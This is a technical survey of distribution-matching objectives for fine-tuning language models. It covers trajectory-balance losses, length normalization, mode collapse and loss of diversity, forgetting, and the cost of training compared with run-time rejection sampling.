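Liu and colleagues also trained two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their method raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on the mathematics benchmarks from 74.5% to 78.3%, while GRPO raised it to 75.8%. Their method raised Qwen3-235B-A22B's score from 81.3% to 83.4% in 30 steps, while GRPO reached 82.4% in 100 steps. FlowRL failed to converge on either model.

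These results are good evidence that the group estimate is stable at large scale, but weaker evidence that it improves accuracy. Without clipping, GFlowRL's 7B average fell from 40.9% to 37.0%, only 0.8 points above FlowRL with random noise, so most of the gain over FlowRL at this size depends on clipping. According to the two papers, GFlowRL also drew 16 answers per prompt in training instead of eight, and used a different temperature and sampling cutoff in testing.

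The clipping may be severe. The limits listed for parameters with the same names are 0.2 and 0.28, and if they apply to g, almost every answer reaches a limit. With a yes-or-no reward, a success rate of 50% and β = 1/8, g starts at −4 for correct answers and +4 for wrong ones, and clipping turns these into −0.2 and +0.28. The training signal then reflects little more than whether an answer was right, which is closer to ordinary policy-gradient training than to matching a distribution. In Liu and colleagues' formula, a positive g lowers an answer's probability, so the wider upper limit mainly strengthens the push away from wrong answers. They say instead that it lets training raise the probability of rare correct answers faster.

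The published formulas are also not quite consistent. The group estimate uses the log-probability ratio of the whole answer, while g uses the ratio per token. If the whole-answer ratio averages 10 in a group of 1,000-token answers, the estimate is about 10 lower than the value that would centre the errors, and every answer gets an extra push upward. If the code follows the formulas, this mismatch may be one reason that clipping helps so much.

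### What length normalization does to the target

Dividing by the number of tokens keeps long answers from dominating the loss, but it also changes the policy that has zero loss. Setting the error to zero and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = a(y) · exp( L · (r(y)/β − log Z) ).

If all answers have L tokens, the part containing Z is the same for all of them, so

π(y) ∝ a(y) · exp( L · r(y)/β ).

The stated target multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/β), but it follows from the published equation that the policy with zero loss uses β/L in place of β, where L is the output length in tokens. In the toy example with two-token outputs and β = 0.5, this raises the share of correct outputs from 88% to 98%. The change is far larger for reasoning models. With GFlowRL's β of 1/8 and answers of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer should get exp(8) ≈ 3,000 times the weight of a wrong one, but at zero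 loss it gets exp(8,000) times. On a prompt with a 1% success rate, the stated target is 97% correct, while the zero-loss policy is practically the same as the filtered model.

Liu and colleagues derive the same L-fold tilt in an appendix but call the approximation mild. The factor containing Z no longer cancels when answer lengths vary, but they expect little distortion because answers to the same prompt usually have similar lengths. Suppose half the correct answers have 1,000 tokens and half have 1,200. If the reference model succeeds 50% of the time, the zero-loss policy favours the longer correct answers by only about 13%. If it succeeds 1% of the time, the longer ones become about 2.3 times as likely as the shorter ones. "Mild" therefore fairly describes the length bias on easy prompts, but not the extra sharpness, which is greatest for long answers and remains when all lengths are equal.

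With a yes-or-no reward, the sharper target still keeps the reference model's ratios among correct answers of equal length. Graded rewards are more of a problem because, with 1,000 tokens and β = 1/8, a difference of 0.01 in reward changes the relative probability of two answers by a factor of exp(80), so almost all the probability goes to the highest-scoring answers. The matching loss that Li and colleagues add to GRPO has a similar problem, because it also uses average log-probabilities per token.

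For answers of equal length, the normalized loss is the ordinary trajectory balance loss at β/L, divided by L². On the policy's own samples, its gradient is therefore proportional to that of KL-penalized training with a penalty weight of β/L instead of β. For FlowRL with 1,000-token answers, the weight is 1/15,000, too small to hold the policy near the reference model. A few hundred updates won't bring the policy close to such a sharp target, but they will push it in nearly the same direction as plain reward maximization. GFlowRL's low sensitivity to β is consistent with this. In 100-step runs with β from 1 to 1/15, its accuracy stayed between 36.4% and 38.2%. With 1,000-token answers, all of these values make the target almost identical to the filtered model.

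Length normalization also makes errors in the constant change the length of answers, which they don't do in ordinary trajectory balance. If log Z is too high by c, the average gradient on the policy's own samples gains an extra term, 2c · ∇E_π[1/L]. Gradient descent on this term makes answers longer, and if log Z is too low, answers get shorter. TBA avoids both effects because it uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Its target is sharp only because Bartoldson and colleagues chose a small β.

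### The Kimi loss

Moonshot AI's models Kimi k1.5 and K2 also use a squared loss of this form, according to Fawkes and Hartford. For each answer, it is

[ β · log( π(y)/π_old(y) ) + r̄ − r(y) ]².

Dividing by β² gives trajectory balance, except that the policy that generated the answers replaces the original reference model and r̄/β replaces log Z. The average reward equals the group estimate when the current policy is the one that generated the answers, because all the log ratios are then zero. It stays close to the estimate while the policy has moved only a little, and using it avoids scoring the whole group again before each update.

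The other substitution has a larger effect, because the target moves each time training replaces π_old with a newer policy. If the policy matched its target exactly in every round, after k rounds it would be proportional to a(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β). In the toy example, five rounds at β = 0.5 would give the tilted distribution at β = 0.1. The loss therefore limits how far the policy moves in one round, but not how far it eventually moves from the original model.

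### Group estimates for other divergences

For their f-trajectory balance losses, published in May 2026, Fawkes and Hartford choose the value of log Z that gives the group the lowest average loss. With the squared loss, that value is the mean of d(y). With total variation, it is the median. With forward KL, the minimum is at

Ẑ = (1/K) · Σ P(yⱼ)/π(yⱼ),

which is the importance-sampling estimate that conditional DPG uses. For the group of ten toy outputs, the three estimates of log Z are 1.10, 0.71 and 1.49, compared with a true value of 1.43. The forward-KL estimate is the closest here, but it can be very noisy when a group happens to contain an output that the policy rarely produces.

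A small β creates a numerical problem for losses that contain exponentials. At β = 0.005, a reward of 1 produces a factor of exp(200). Fawkes and Hartford therefore multiply the log-probability difference Δ by β before applying the loss. The minimum stays at the same policy, but the divergence changes. For forward KL, the slope of the loss becomes

1 − (p(y)/π(y))^β,

which is α-DPG's pseudo-reward with the sign reversed and α = 1 − β. At β = 0.005, the loss that they call forward KL therefore corresponds to an α-divergence with α = 0.995, which is almost reverse KL. It can still behave differently from the squared loss during training, because differences in reward remain large after the rescaling.

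The language-model experiments with answers 50 updates old covered Qwen2.5 models and OLMo-2 7B, with three runs of 300 steps per setting. Standard GRPO didn't work with such old answers. A version of PPO with several corrections for old answers gave inconsistent results across models. The f-trajectory balance losses worked without clipping or importance weights.

This is stronger evidence for off-policy training than the TBA mathematics result, where most samples were at most three updates old. It also contrasts with FlowRL, which lost nine points without importance weights even though its samples were much fresher. The two methods differ in their constants, length normalization and rewards, so the experiments don't show which difference matters.

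### Correcting errors and avoiding them

A good estimate of Z doesn't help with answers that training never samples. In October 2026, Dall'Antonia and colleagues examined how trajectory balance deals with such gaps. When the samples come from the policy, there are two ways to lower the average loss. The policy can correct its errors on the outputs it samples, or it can stop producing outputs with large errors. The full gradient of the average loss includes both:

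∇E_π[loss(y)] = E_π[∇loss(y)] + E_π[ loss(y) · ∇log π(y) ].

Standard training uses only the first term, which treats the samples as fixed. The equality with reverse KL applies only to this term. In the toy example, the policy that favours y₂ has its largest squared errors on y₁ and y₃, which it produces too rarely. The second term would make them even rarer and shift more probability to y₂.

Dall'Antonia and colleagues reverse the second term only for outputs that the policy produces too rarely. In the example, this pushes y₁ and y₃ further upward. Reversing the term for every output would also reinforce outputs that are already too common, so training could settle on the wrong distribution.

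The experiments covered grids, sequences and peptides, but not language models. On a grid where the high-reward regions form two rings, the total variation distance from the target was 0.11 with the new method and 0.64 with trajectory balance. In a search for antimicrobial peptides, the new method found about 11,600 distinct candidates that passed a computational screen. Trajectory balance with a learned constant found 111, and Contrastive Balance, which cancels the constant, found 107.

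## Degeneration, loss of diversity and forgetting

Fine-tuning can cause a language model to write incoherent text that still scores well, to write good text but give nearly the same answer every time, or to lose abilities on tasks that were not part of the fine-tuning. Researchers sometimes call all of these problems "collapse" or "forgetting", but they have different causes, and distribution matching protects against them to different degrees.

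Each failure also needs its own measurement. A reader can recognize incoherence from a single output. Repetition shows up only across many outputs, for example as word overlap between samples or as a low pass@k at large k. Developers have to test the model on other tasks to find lost abilities.

The divergence KL(π‖a) from the reference model a can be as large for a policy π that repeats one fluent sentence as for one that writes nonsense, so it doesn't distinguish repetition from incoherence. If π always produces the same text y, the divergence equals −log a(y). For an ordinary sentence of 40 tokens, each with a probability of 5% under the reference model, that is about 120 nats.

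### The argument for matching

The case that distribution matching prevents incoherence and repetition has three steps:

1. Many policies earn the same expected reward, including policies that always give the same answer. The reward therefore provides no reason to prefer a varied policy.
2. A target built from the reference model breaks the tie. Only one distribution matches it, and that distribution inherits the reference model's fluency and variety.
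3. Training brings the policy close to the target.

The toy example supports step 1, since the filtered model and the policy that always answers y₁ both earn a reward of 1. A tie alone wouldn't make a varied policy repetitive, though. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why training drifts away from variety. For a policy with one adjustable score per output, exact gradient ascent on the expected reward gives

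d/dt log( π(i)/π(j) ) = π(i) · u(i) − π(j) · u(j),

where u(i) is the reward of output i minus the policy's average reward. Two correct answers have the same u, so the more probable one pulls further ahead, and its growing lead speeds up the process.

This effect is large in the toy example. If training starts from the reference model and follows the exact gradient until 99% of outputs are correct, the policy outputs y₂ about 78% of the time, y₃ 17% and y₁ 4%, whereas the filtered model would output them 44%, 36% and 20% of the time. The calculation has no sampling noise, and all correct answers get the same reward.

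Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable and say that their equation holds under KL regularization as long as the objective remains expected reward. But a KL penalty changes the objective, and the new optimum is the tilted distribution, which keeps the reference model's ratios among equally rewarded answers. Their result therefore applies only to training without a penalty.

Their remedy divides each reward by the frequency of that outcome in the sampled group. The policy then converges to giving each outcome a probability proportional to its reward, so each correct answer in the toy example gets a probability of one third. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, the new method covered all four, while GRPO and FlowRL each concentrated on one, even though FlowRL's stated aim is to match the whole reward distribution. The new method's advantage was much smaller on a four-dimensional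 grid.

For free text, dividing by frequency requires a rule for which outputs count as the same. Two long answers are almost never identical, so without such a rule each would have the same frequency in its group and the division would change nothing. A developer could count how often each final answer occurs, but would then have no control over variety in the reasoning.

### The 2020 experiments on single outputs

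The early evidence for matching comes from Khalifa and colleagues, who tested GDC on 17 requirements that apply to every output. Nine required a particular word. The most frequent of these words was "US", which appeared in about 7 of every 1,000 GPT-2 texts, and the rarest was "amusing", which appeared in about 6 of every 100,000. Four required a word from a list on one topic, and four required a classifier to label the text a certain way, for example as "very positive" or as clickbait.

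They compared GDC to PPO with a KL penalty and to two versions of REINFORCE. One version used the check as its reward, and the other used the score P(y) = a(y)·v(y), which includes the reference model's probability.

In samples of 10,000 texts for the "very positive" requirement, three methods failed in different ways. REINFORCE produced text such as "high quality performance high quality performance product". Each published example appeared only once, so the problem was incoherence more than repetition of whole texts. REINFORCE with P(y) as its reward wrote the same fluent sentence, which thanks readers for supporting journalism, all 10,000 times. The KL-penalized policy wrote that sentence 4,418 times and another one 3,560 times, so two sentences made up about 80% of its output. The GDC examples were fluent, and each appeared once.

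Including the reference model in the score kept the output fluent, but the result for P(y) shows that this isn't enough to keep it varied. A policy that maximizes P(y) should produce only the text with the highest score, which is y₂ in the toy example. To keep the output varied, the policy would have had to reproduce the distribution.

On average across the 17 requirements, GDC stayed closest to GPT-2, came closest to the filtered model and had the most varied output. The KL-penalized policy met the requirements slightly more often but was less varied and less stable. GDC's success rate was still rising after 30,000 steps and had not reached 100%. Khalifa and colleagues point out that a model can trivially reach a perfect success rate by always writing the same acceptable sentence.

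The target of KL-penalized training also keeps the reference model's ratios among passing texts, so this comparison doesn't show that its target was worse. One sentence could make up 44% of that target only if GPT-2 already produced it in a large share of its passing texts, which is very unlikely. The policy still became repetitive, so the failure was in step 3.

### When the target itself is narrow

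Step 2 assumes that the target is varied. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common settings give a target with almost no variety, so a perfectly trained policy would have none either. The tilted distribution determines how likely any two outputs are relative to each other:

log( p(y)/p(y′) ) = log( a(y)/a(y′) ) + ( r(y) − r(y′) ) / β.

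With β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 adds 100 to this logarithm, which multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. If a reward model rates two essays 0.8 and 0.9, the target therefore contains practically only the second, however small the real difference in quality.

Equal rewards cause a different problem, because the target then keeps the reference model's probability ratios between responses at every β. If one correct method is 1,000 times as common as another before training, it remains 1,000 times as common in the target, whatever the value of β.

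When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, β determines which output is more common. If y₁ has a reward of 1 and y₂ a reward of 0.9 in the toy example, where y₂ starts out 2.2 times as likely, the two are equally common in the target when β = 0.1/log 2.2 ≈ 0.127. Above this value y₂ is more common, and below it y₁ is. No single β can therefore make many good answers equally common unless the differences in their rewards happen to offset the differences in their reference probabilities at that β.

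GX-Chen and colleagues also show that a flexible policy can fit multiple peaks of a target distribution with either reverse or forward KL. They find that the usual description, in which reverse KL leads the policy to fit one peak and forward KL leads it to cover them all, holds when the policy can't represent the target, as when a single bell curve has to fit two peaks.

Their remedy is Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the rewards so that all good outputs are equally likely in the target. The developer chooses a threshold for a good output. In each batch, MARA takes the good output z that the reference model finds most probable and gives every good output y the new reward

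r̄(y) = r(z) + β · ( log a(z) − log a(y) ).

The bonus cancels the difference in reference probability, because a(y)·exp(r̄(y)/β) now has the same value for every good output. Bad outputs keep their original rewards. In the toy example at β = 0.5, the anchor is y₂, and the rewards for y₁ and y₃ rise to 1.39 and 1.10:

| Target, β = 0.5 | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | y₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 0.176 | 0.388 | 0.317 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
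| MARA | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.046 | 0.046 |

MARA's exact optimum makes every string above the reward threshold equally likely, including any strange strings that the reference model would almost never generate. A target proportional to reward has the same weakness. In practice, the training samples come from the policy, which may never produce most of these strings.

### Experiments with MARA

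In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B had to produce either 1 or 2 and received a reward of 1 for each valid answer. With ordinary KL-penalized training, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers, across several values of β and random seeds. With MARA, many runs produced both almost equally often and were just as accurate.

GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to the target, but the target explains only part of it. Most, but not all, of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which was more likely under the original model. The target has the same ratio of 1s to 2s in every run, so the difference in which number the runs settled on must come from training. MARA still helped, probably because rarer answers get a larger reward.

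They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat requests with a reward model. The table shows the reward from the reward model used in training, the reward from a different model on test prompts, and two measures of variety. Answers count as distinct only if they differ in function, not just in wording.

| Method | Training reward | Test reward | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
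| Starting model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA had the best test rewards, which suggests that it exploited the training reward model less. The evidence on variety is weaker because the standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version stands out, and only slightly. Every method lowered semantic diversity compared with the starting model.

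In a third test, MARA modified REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for designing drug molecules. The modified version found about 4% more distinct high-scoring molecules at the lower of two quality thresholds and 11% to 12% more at the higher one. Broader measures of chemical variety stayed about the same.

### The target or the divergence

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) state on the project page for the published version that the objective causes collapse regardless of which algorithm trains the policy. Kruszewski and colleagues keep the filtered model as the target and instead attribute the loss of diversity to the reverse KL divergence, which penalizes a policy only lightly for dropping correct answers.

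GX-Chen and colleagues consider a distribution diverse only if all high-reward outputs have high probability, whereas Kruszewski and colleagues want to preserve the reference model's mix of correct answers. If filtering the reference model for correct answers leaves one answer at 99% and another at 1%, the result meets the second standard but not the first.

The explanations also depend on different assumptions about whether training reaches the target. If it does, GX-Chen and colleagues are right that a small β with graded rewards leaves almost no variety. The choice of divergence matters only if the policy falls short of the target, in which case Kruszewski and colleagues' explanation can apply.

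With yes-or-no rewards, the filtered model and the tilted distribution both give every correct answer a higher probability than the reference model does. A policy that matched either target would therefore have at least the reference model's pass@k at every k. In the Lean experiments, however, the model solved fewer test theorems in 256 attempts after GRPO without a penalty than it did before training. The target can't explain this drop, but imperfect training or poor generalization from the training problems to the test problems could.

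### Policies that cannot reach the target

Dymetman explains how a policy's limits can turn a varied target into a repetitive model. For two policies π and π′ with accuracies μ and μ′,

KL(π‖p_β) − KL(π′‖p_β) = [ KL(π‖a) − KL(π′‖a) ] − (μ − μ′)/β.

The first bracket compares how far the policies are from the reference model and doesn't depend on β. The last term compares their accuracy and grows without limit as β falls.

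This explains why the ranking of the balanced and lopsided toy policies reverses as β falls. The lopsided policy's divergence from the reference model is 1.22, which is 0.78 higher than the balanced policy's 0.44. Its accuracy is also five points higher, and dividing that advantage by β gives 0.05/0.5 = 0.10 at β = 0.5, which is less than 0.78, but 0.05/0.05 = 1.00 at β = 0.05, which is more.

If the filtered model were available, it would beat both at a small β, because it is always correct and accuracy then counts for more than distance from the reference model. But if the network can't represent the filtered model, the most accurate policies it can represent may be repetitive ones. A network can easily learn to repeat one correct answer, because it only needs to make one particular token likely at each position. To reproduce the filtered model, it has to get the probabilities right at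 every point where correct answers diverge.

Dymetman's experiment used three-token sequences and a policy that can't connect the last token to the first. A strong tilt left this policy at a total variation distance of about 0.67 from the filtered model, although another policy with the same restriction was 0.37 away. The first policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its outputs are, fell from about 3.1 to 0.04, while the filtered model's is about 2.0. With eight randomly generated reference models, policies trained at β = 0.02 were more than 99% correct on average, but their average distance was 0.70.

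As β fell, the distance first shrank because probability moved from wrong sequences to correct ones. Below a β of roughly 0.2, few wrong sequences remained, and the distance grew because the policy increasingly concentrated on a few correct ones. Forward KL rose throughout because it is very sensitive to correct sequences that the policy gives too little probability. Accuracy improved steadily, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed this concentration.

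Dymetman describes the link to large models as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. Misspecification explains only part of the result, because the collapse from three sequences to one happened when gradient ascent failed to find a better policy. The experiment shows that adding a reference model to the objective can't preserve diversity when β is small and the policy can't match the target.

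### Targets that move with the policy

The target in these arguments stays fixed while the policy changes. But much reinforcement learning drops the KL penalty, and *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the target of such training moves. For a yes-or-no reward, the target is the current policy conditioned on the output being correct, which is the filtered model with the current policy in place of the reference model.

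An ideal update would multiply the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which would preserve their ratios and leave the moving target unchanged. Real updates use a limited number of samples, so by chance they favour some correct answers over others. Later updates can correct this error if the target is fixed, but if the target moves, the error becomes part of the next target.

Suppose two correct answers are equally likely, and a noisy update raises one of them, picked at random, to 60% and lowers the other to 40%. Each answer's probability is still 50% on average, but whichever one rises, the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats. The next update starts from the uneven split and is as likely to widen it as to narrow it. Over many updates, one answer can disappear entirely, even though the reward did not favour the other.

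Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls in this way when every sampled output gets the same reward. The proof assumes that entropy is concave in the parameters along every possible update. Entropy is always concave in the probabilities, but not always in a neural network's parameters.

The researchers tested the prediction that entropy falls on average by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on its own answers to school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for every answer. Entropy declined over time even though the identical rewards gave the model nothing to learn. In a second test, every answer got a reward of −1. This usually penalizes common answers and raises entropy, but the theory still predicts an average fall because of rare, large drops, which the researchers observed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a baseline from the reward reduced the noise and slowed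 the loss of entropy, while the final training reward stayed similar.

A fall in total entropy isn't always a loss of useful variety. If ρ is the policy's accuracy, then

H(π) = h(ρ) + ρ · H(correct) + (1 − ρ) · H(wrong),

where h(ρ) is the entropy of whether an answer is correct and the other two terms measure the variety among correct and among wrong answers. In these experiments, wrong answers were usually several times as varied as correct ones by this measure. Entropy therefore falls as accuracy rises, even if the mix of correct answers stays exactly the same. Only H(correct) shows whether the model has become more repetitive in its correct answers.

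To stop the drift, Huang and colleagues penalize the divergence between the policy and the reference model after conditioning both on the answer being correct. The conditioned reference model is the filtered model, so this penalty restores a fixed target for the mix of correct answers without limiting how many answers are correct. For each group of samples, the method calculates log(π(y)/a(y)) for every correct answer, where π is the policy and a is the reference model, then subtracts the average over the correct answers and penalizes the difference.

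The penalty therefore lowers the probability of correct answers that have gained more than average and raises the probability of the other correct answers. If every answer in the group is correct, the centred values equal the trajectory balance errors computed with a group estimate of the normalizing constant. The two methods differ when the group also contains wrong answers, which the conditional penalty excludes.

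Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO on the MATH dataset and compared a conditional penalty with the ordinary one. The conditional penalty at weight 1 preserved the variety of correct answers about as well as the ordinary penalty at weight 0.3, and it gave consistently higher accuracy. Without any penalty, the model did well on problems similar to the training set, but its pass@k collapsed on a much harder competition set. The results come from one small model, and the listed settings give a single random seed.

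### Does alignment need varied answers?

The argument for matching also assumes that variety is worth keeping. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that, contrary to their expectation, distribution matching did no better than reward maximization on moral questions. Such questions seem a natural case for variety, since people with different values can defend different answers.

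They used MoReBench, a benchmark with detailed criteria for judging the reasoning in each answer. One part presents everyday dilemmas, and the other asks for reasoning within a given theory, such as utilitarianism. GPT-5 was too expensive to use as a judge during training, so they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate its ratings. The smaller model agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of ratings for the dilemmas but only 69% for the theory questions.

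The table shows the average score of a single answer. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, and REINFORCE++ adds a normalized baseline to REINFORCE.

| Method | Dilemmas, Qwen2.5-7B | Dilemmas, Llama-3.1-8B | Theory, Qwen2.5-7B | Theory, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
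| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

DAPO had the highest score in every column. FlowRL, the only matching method in the study, beat PPO and GRPO in every column and came second in three of the four. The differences among the reward-maximizing methods are as large as the gap between FlowRL and DAPO, so the details of an algorithm seem to matter more here than whether it matches a distribution or maximizes reward.

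To explain the result, Zhang and colleagues took several questions and mapped 500 high-scoring answers to each by meaning. Answers to mathematics problems formed several clusters, while answers to moral dilemmas formed one dense cluster. In one dilemma, a fashion blogger must decide whether to praise a poor dress in return for career opportunities. Six answers, two from each of three methods including FlowRL, all recommended an honest but constructive review and a private message to the brand.

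These results support the narrow conclusion that a developer who wants a high average score under these criteria doesn't need a method designed for variety. They are weaker evidence about whether people need varied answers, because the study reports the score of one answer and the average over eight, and neither measure rewards a model for offering different defensible views. The map shows which high-scoring answers the models produced, but not which answers people with different values would accept. FlowRL is also a weak test of distribution matching, because its loss divides log-probabilities by answer length, which makes it behave much like reward maximization on long answers.

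### Lost abilities on other tasks

Papers on distributional policy gradients often use "forgetting" for any drift from the original model, including a loss of fluency or variety on the training task. Losing the ability to do other tasks is a separate problem. A target for mathematics prompts doesn't specify how the model should answer a history question, but both tasks use the same parameters, so training on mathematics can change the model's answers about history.

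*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Llama and Qwen models. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes forward KL on a fixed set of examples, while KL-penalized reinforcement learning minimizes reverse KL on fresh samples from the policy. Across instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic, models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less and learned the new task at least as well. Further experiments traced the reduced forgetting to the fresh samples, not to the KL penalty or the advantage estimator.

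This result may not apply to DPG, even though DPG minimizes forward KL, because the comparison changed the target and the source of the samples along with the divergence. The supervised examples came from outside the model and could pull it toward an unfamiliar style. DPG's target is a reweighted version of the model itself, and DPG can train on the policy's own samples.

*RL's Razor* by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) suggests that forgetting depends more on how far the model moves from the original than on which divergence is used in training. Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models, measured on the new task. In a small test with images of digits, the model could answer with any digit of the same parity as the one shown, so many labellings were fully correct. Supervised training on the correct labelling closest to the original model caused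 even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The filtered model is likewise the closest distribution to the original model that is always correct. But neither paper tested DPG or a GFlowNet loss, so the benefit for those methods remains a prediction.

Minimizing reverse KL on fresh samples can also make a model lose abilities. Huang and colleagues trained small student models to imitate a teacher, either by supervised training on the teacher's answers or by minimizing reverse KL on the student's own answers. When the teacher was a slightly improved version of the student, reverse KL gave average mathematics scores 0.6 to 1.0 points higher. With a much stronger teacher, supervised training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.3% to 47.5%, while reverse KL lowered it to 3.2%.

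They explain both results by the noise in the gradient. Under reverse KL, each sample's weight depends on the log ratio between the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The weight is zero when the two models agree, so the gradient has little noise near the target. When the teacher gives the student's answers very low probability, the weights become large and the gradient very noisy. However, a large gap in scores doesn't always make reverse KL fail. Another student started with a score of 53.6% and reached about 72% with either method under the same teacher.

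## Training once or sampling at run time

Fine-tuning a model toward a target distribution takes a lot of computation before the first output, while sampling from the target at run time takes extra computation for every output. Training once is the better choice if five conditions hold:

1. Users will need many samples from the target.
2. The target stays the same over that time.
3. The network can represent the target, at least approximately.
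4. Training finds a good approximation.
5. The remaining errors do little harm.

### The break-even point

Rejection sampling for a yes-or-no filter draws from the reference model until a sample passes. If one sample in 100 passes, each accepted output takes 100 draws on average. A training run of 200 steps with 512 samples each, the size of the Lean runs, takes 102,400 draws. If the trained model's outputs always pass, each one takes a single draw instead of 100, so training uses fewer draws in total after about 1,030 outputs.

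More generally, let A be the reference model's pass rate, μ the trained model's pass rate and T the number of draws in training. The break-even number of outputs is

T / (1/A − 1/μ).

| Pass rate before training | Trained model always passes | Trained model passes half the time | Always passes, counting updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 102,400 | never | 512,000 |
| 10% | 11,400 | 12,800 | 56,900 |
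| 1% | 1,034 | 1,045 | 5,170 |
| 0.1% | 103 | 103 | 513 |

When the original model rarely passes the filter, the trained model's pass rate has little effect on the break-even point. If the original model passes 1% of the time, a trained model that fails half the time delays the break-even point by only 11 outputs.

The last column adds the compute used to learn from the samples. By a common estimate, a gradient update on a text takes about three times as much compute as generating it, and scoring the text with the reference model takes about as much as generating it. Each training sample therefore uses as much compute as five draws. Developers also rarely find good settings in one run. Thirteen full runs, one for each value of α that Kruszewski and colleagues tried, would move the break-even point at a 1% pass rate to about 67,000 outputs.

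The estimate in the bottom row is optimistic. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a batch of 512 samples has only a 40% chance of containing a passing text, so 200 steps would probably not be enough to train the model.

An average pass rate across prompts can be misleading. If the reference model passes 99% of the time on one prompt and 1% of the time on another, its average pass rate is 50%, but rejection sampling takes an average of about 50 draws per output, not 2. Almost all the savings from training come from the hard prompt. If a user needs only one output for each prompt, training is worthwhile only if it carries over to new prompts, as it did in Hu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment.

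Sampling at run time makes the user wait, as well as using computation. At a 1% pass rate, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 draws all fail, and it takes 459 draws to have a 99% chance of at least one success. Drawing in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

### When the requirements change

A developer who samples at run time can change the filter or the value of β at any moment, without the retraining that a fine-tuned model would need. If the filter in the 1% example changes after every 500 outputs, rejection sampling uses about 50,000 draws between changes, and retraining each time uses more than 100,000.

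Whether the old trained model is still useful depends on the direction of the change. In the toy example, the balanced policy gives y₁ to y₅ probabilities of 0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028 and 0.042. If the developer tightens the check so that only y₁ and y₂ pass, 60% of the policy's outputs pass, compared with 32% of the reference model's, and they contain y₁ and y₂ in the right ratio.

Suppose the check accepts y₁ and y₄ instead. The new filtered model gives y₁ a probability of 0.29 and y₄ 0.71. The old policy passes 21% of the time, less than the reference model's 35%, and 87% of its passing outputs are y₁. Training has made y₄ rare, so it's better to start again from the reference model.

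### What an autoregressive model cannot represent

In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) point out that fine-tuning can't reduce the probability of any text to zero, whichever loss a developer uses, because a softmax never outputs exact zeros. A model that fails one time in 1,000 will produce about 1,000 failures in a million outputs, which may be acceptable for a topic requirement but not for a safety rule.

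The amount of computation per token sets a more fundamental limit. Pachet and Roy's hardness result applies to computing a target's next-token probabilities exactly. In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) proved that some targets cannot even be approximated, however much data and computation go into training.

Lin and colleagues give the example of a distribution over strings that consist of a logical formula followed by a true-or-false assignment that satisfies it. Scoring a string is easy because it only requires checking the assignment. But a model given a formula must compute the probability that the assignment begins with 1, which is above zero only if some solution begins with 1. They show how to turn any formula into one that always has a solution, but has a solution beginning with 1 only if the original formula can be satisfied.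 A model with the right next-token probabilities would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, for which no efficient method is known.

The proof assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly. This means that no family of programs whose size and running time grow only polynomially with the length of the problem can solve satisfiability, even if someone uses unlimited computation to prepare a separate program for each length. A trained network is a program of this kind, and the preparation produces its parameters. Under this assumption, its number of parameters would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text.

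Under the same assumption, no compact autoregressive model can even approximate every next-token probability to within a constant factor, with or without random numbers. This limit holds even for some targets that give every string a positive probability, so softening a filter into a tilted distribution may not avoid it.

Kim and colleagues prove, under the weaker assumption that P ≠ NP, that for some efficient reference model and efficient check, no efficient autoregressive model has exactly the filtered distribution. Softmax models already cannot match it exactly because they never output exact zeros, so the theorem mainly adds that a network able to output them would fail too. Neither complexity assumption has been proved, though most specialists believe both.

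These are worst-case results, and they don't prevent a network from learning to write biographies with a given gender balance. They matter most when a check verifies the solution to a hard search problem, as with proofs, programs and puzzles. Run-time sampling doesn't make such problems easy either, since rejection sampling may need an enormous number of draws. But it can take more draws on a hard problem, while a standard network does about the same amount of computation for every token.

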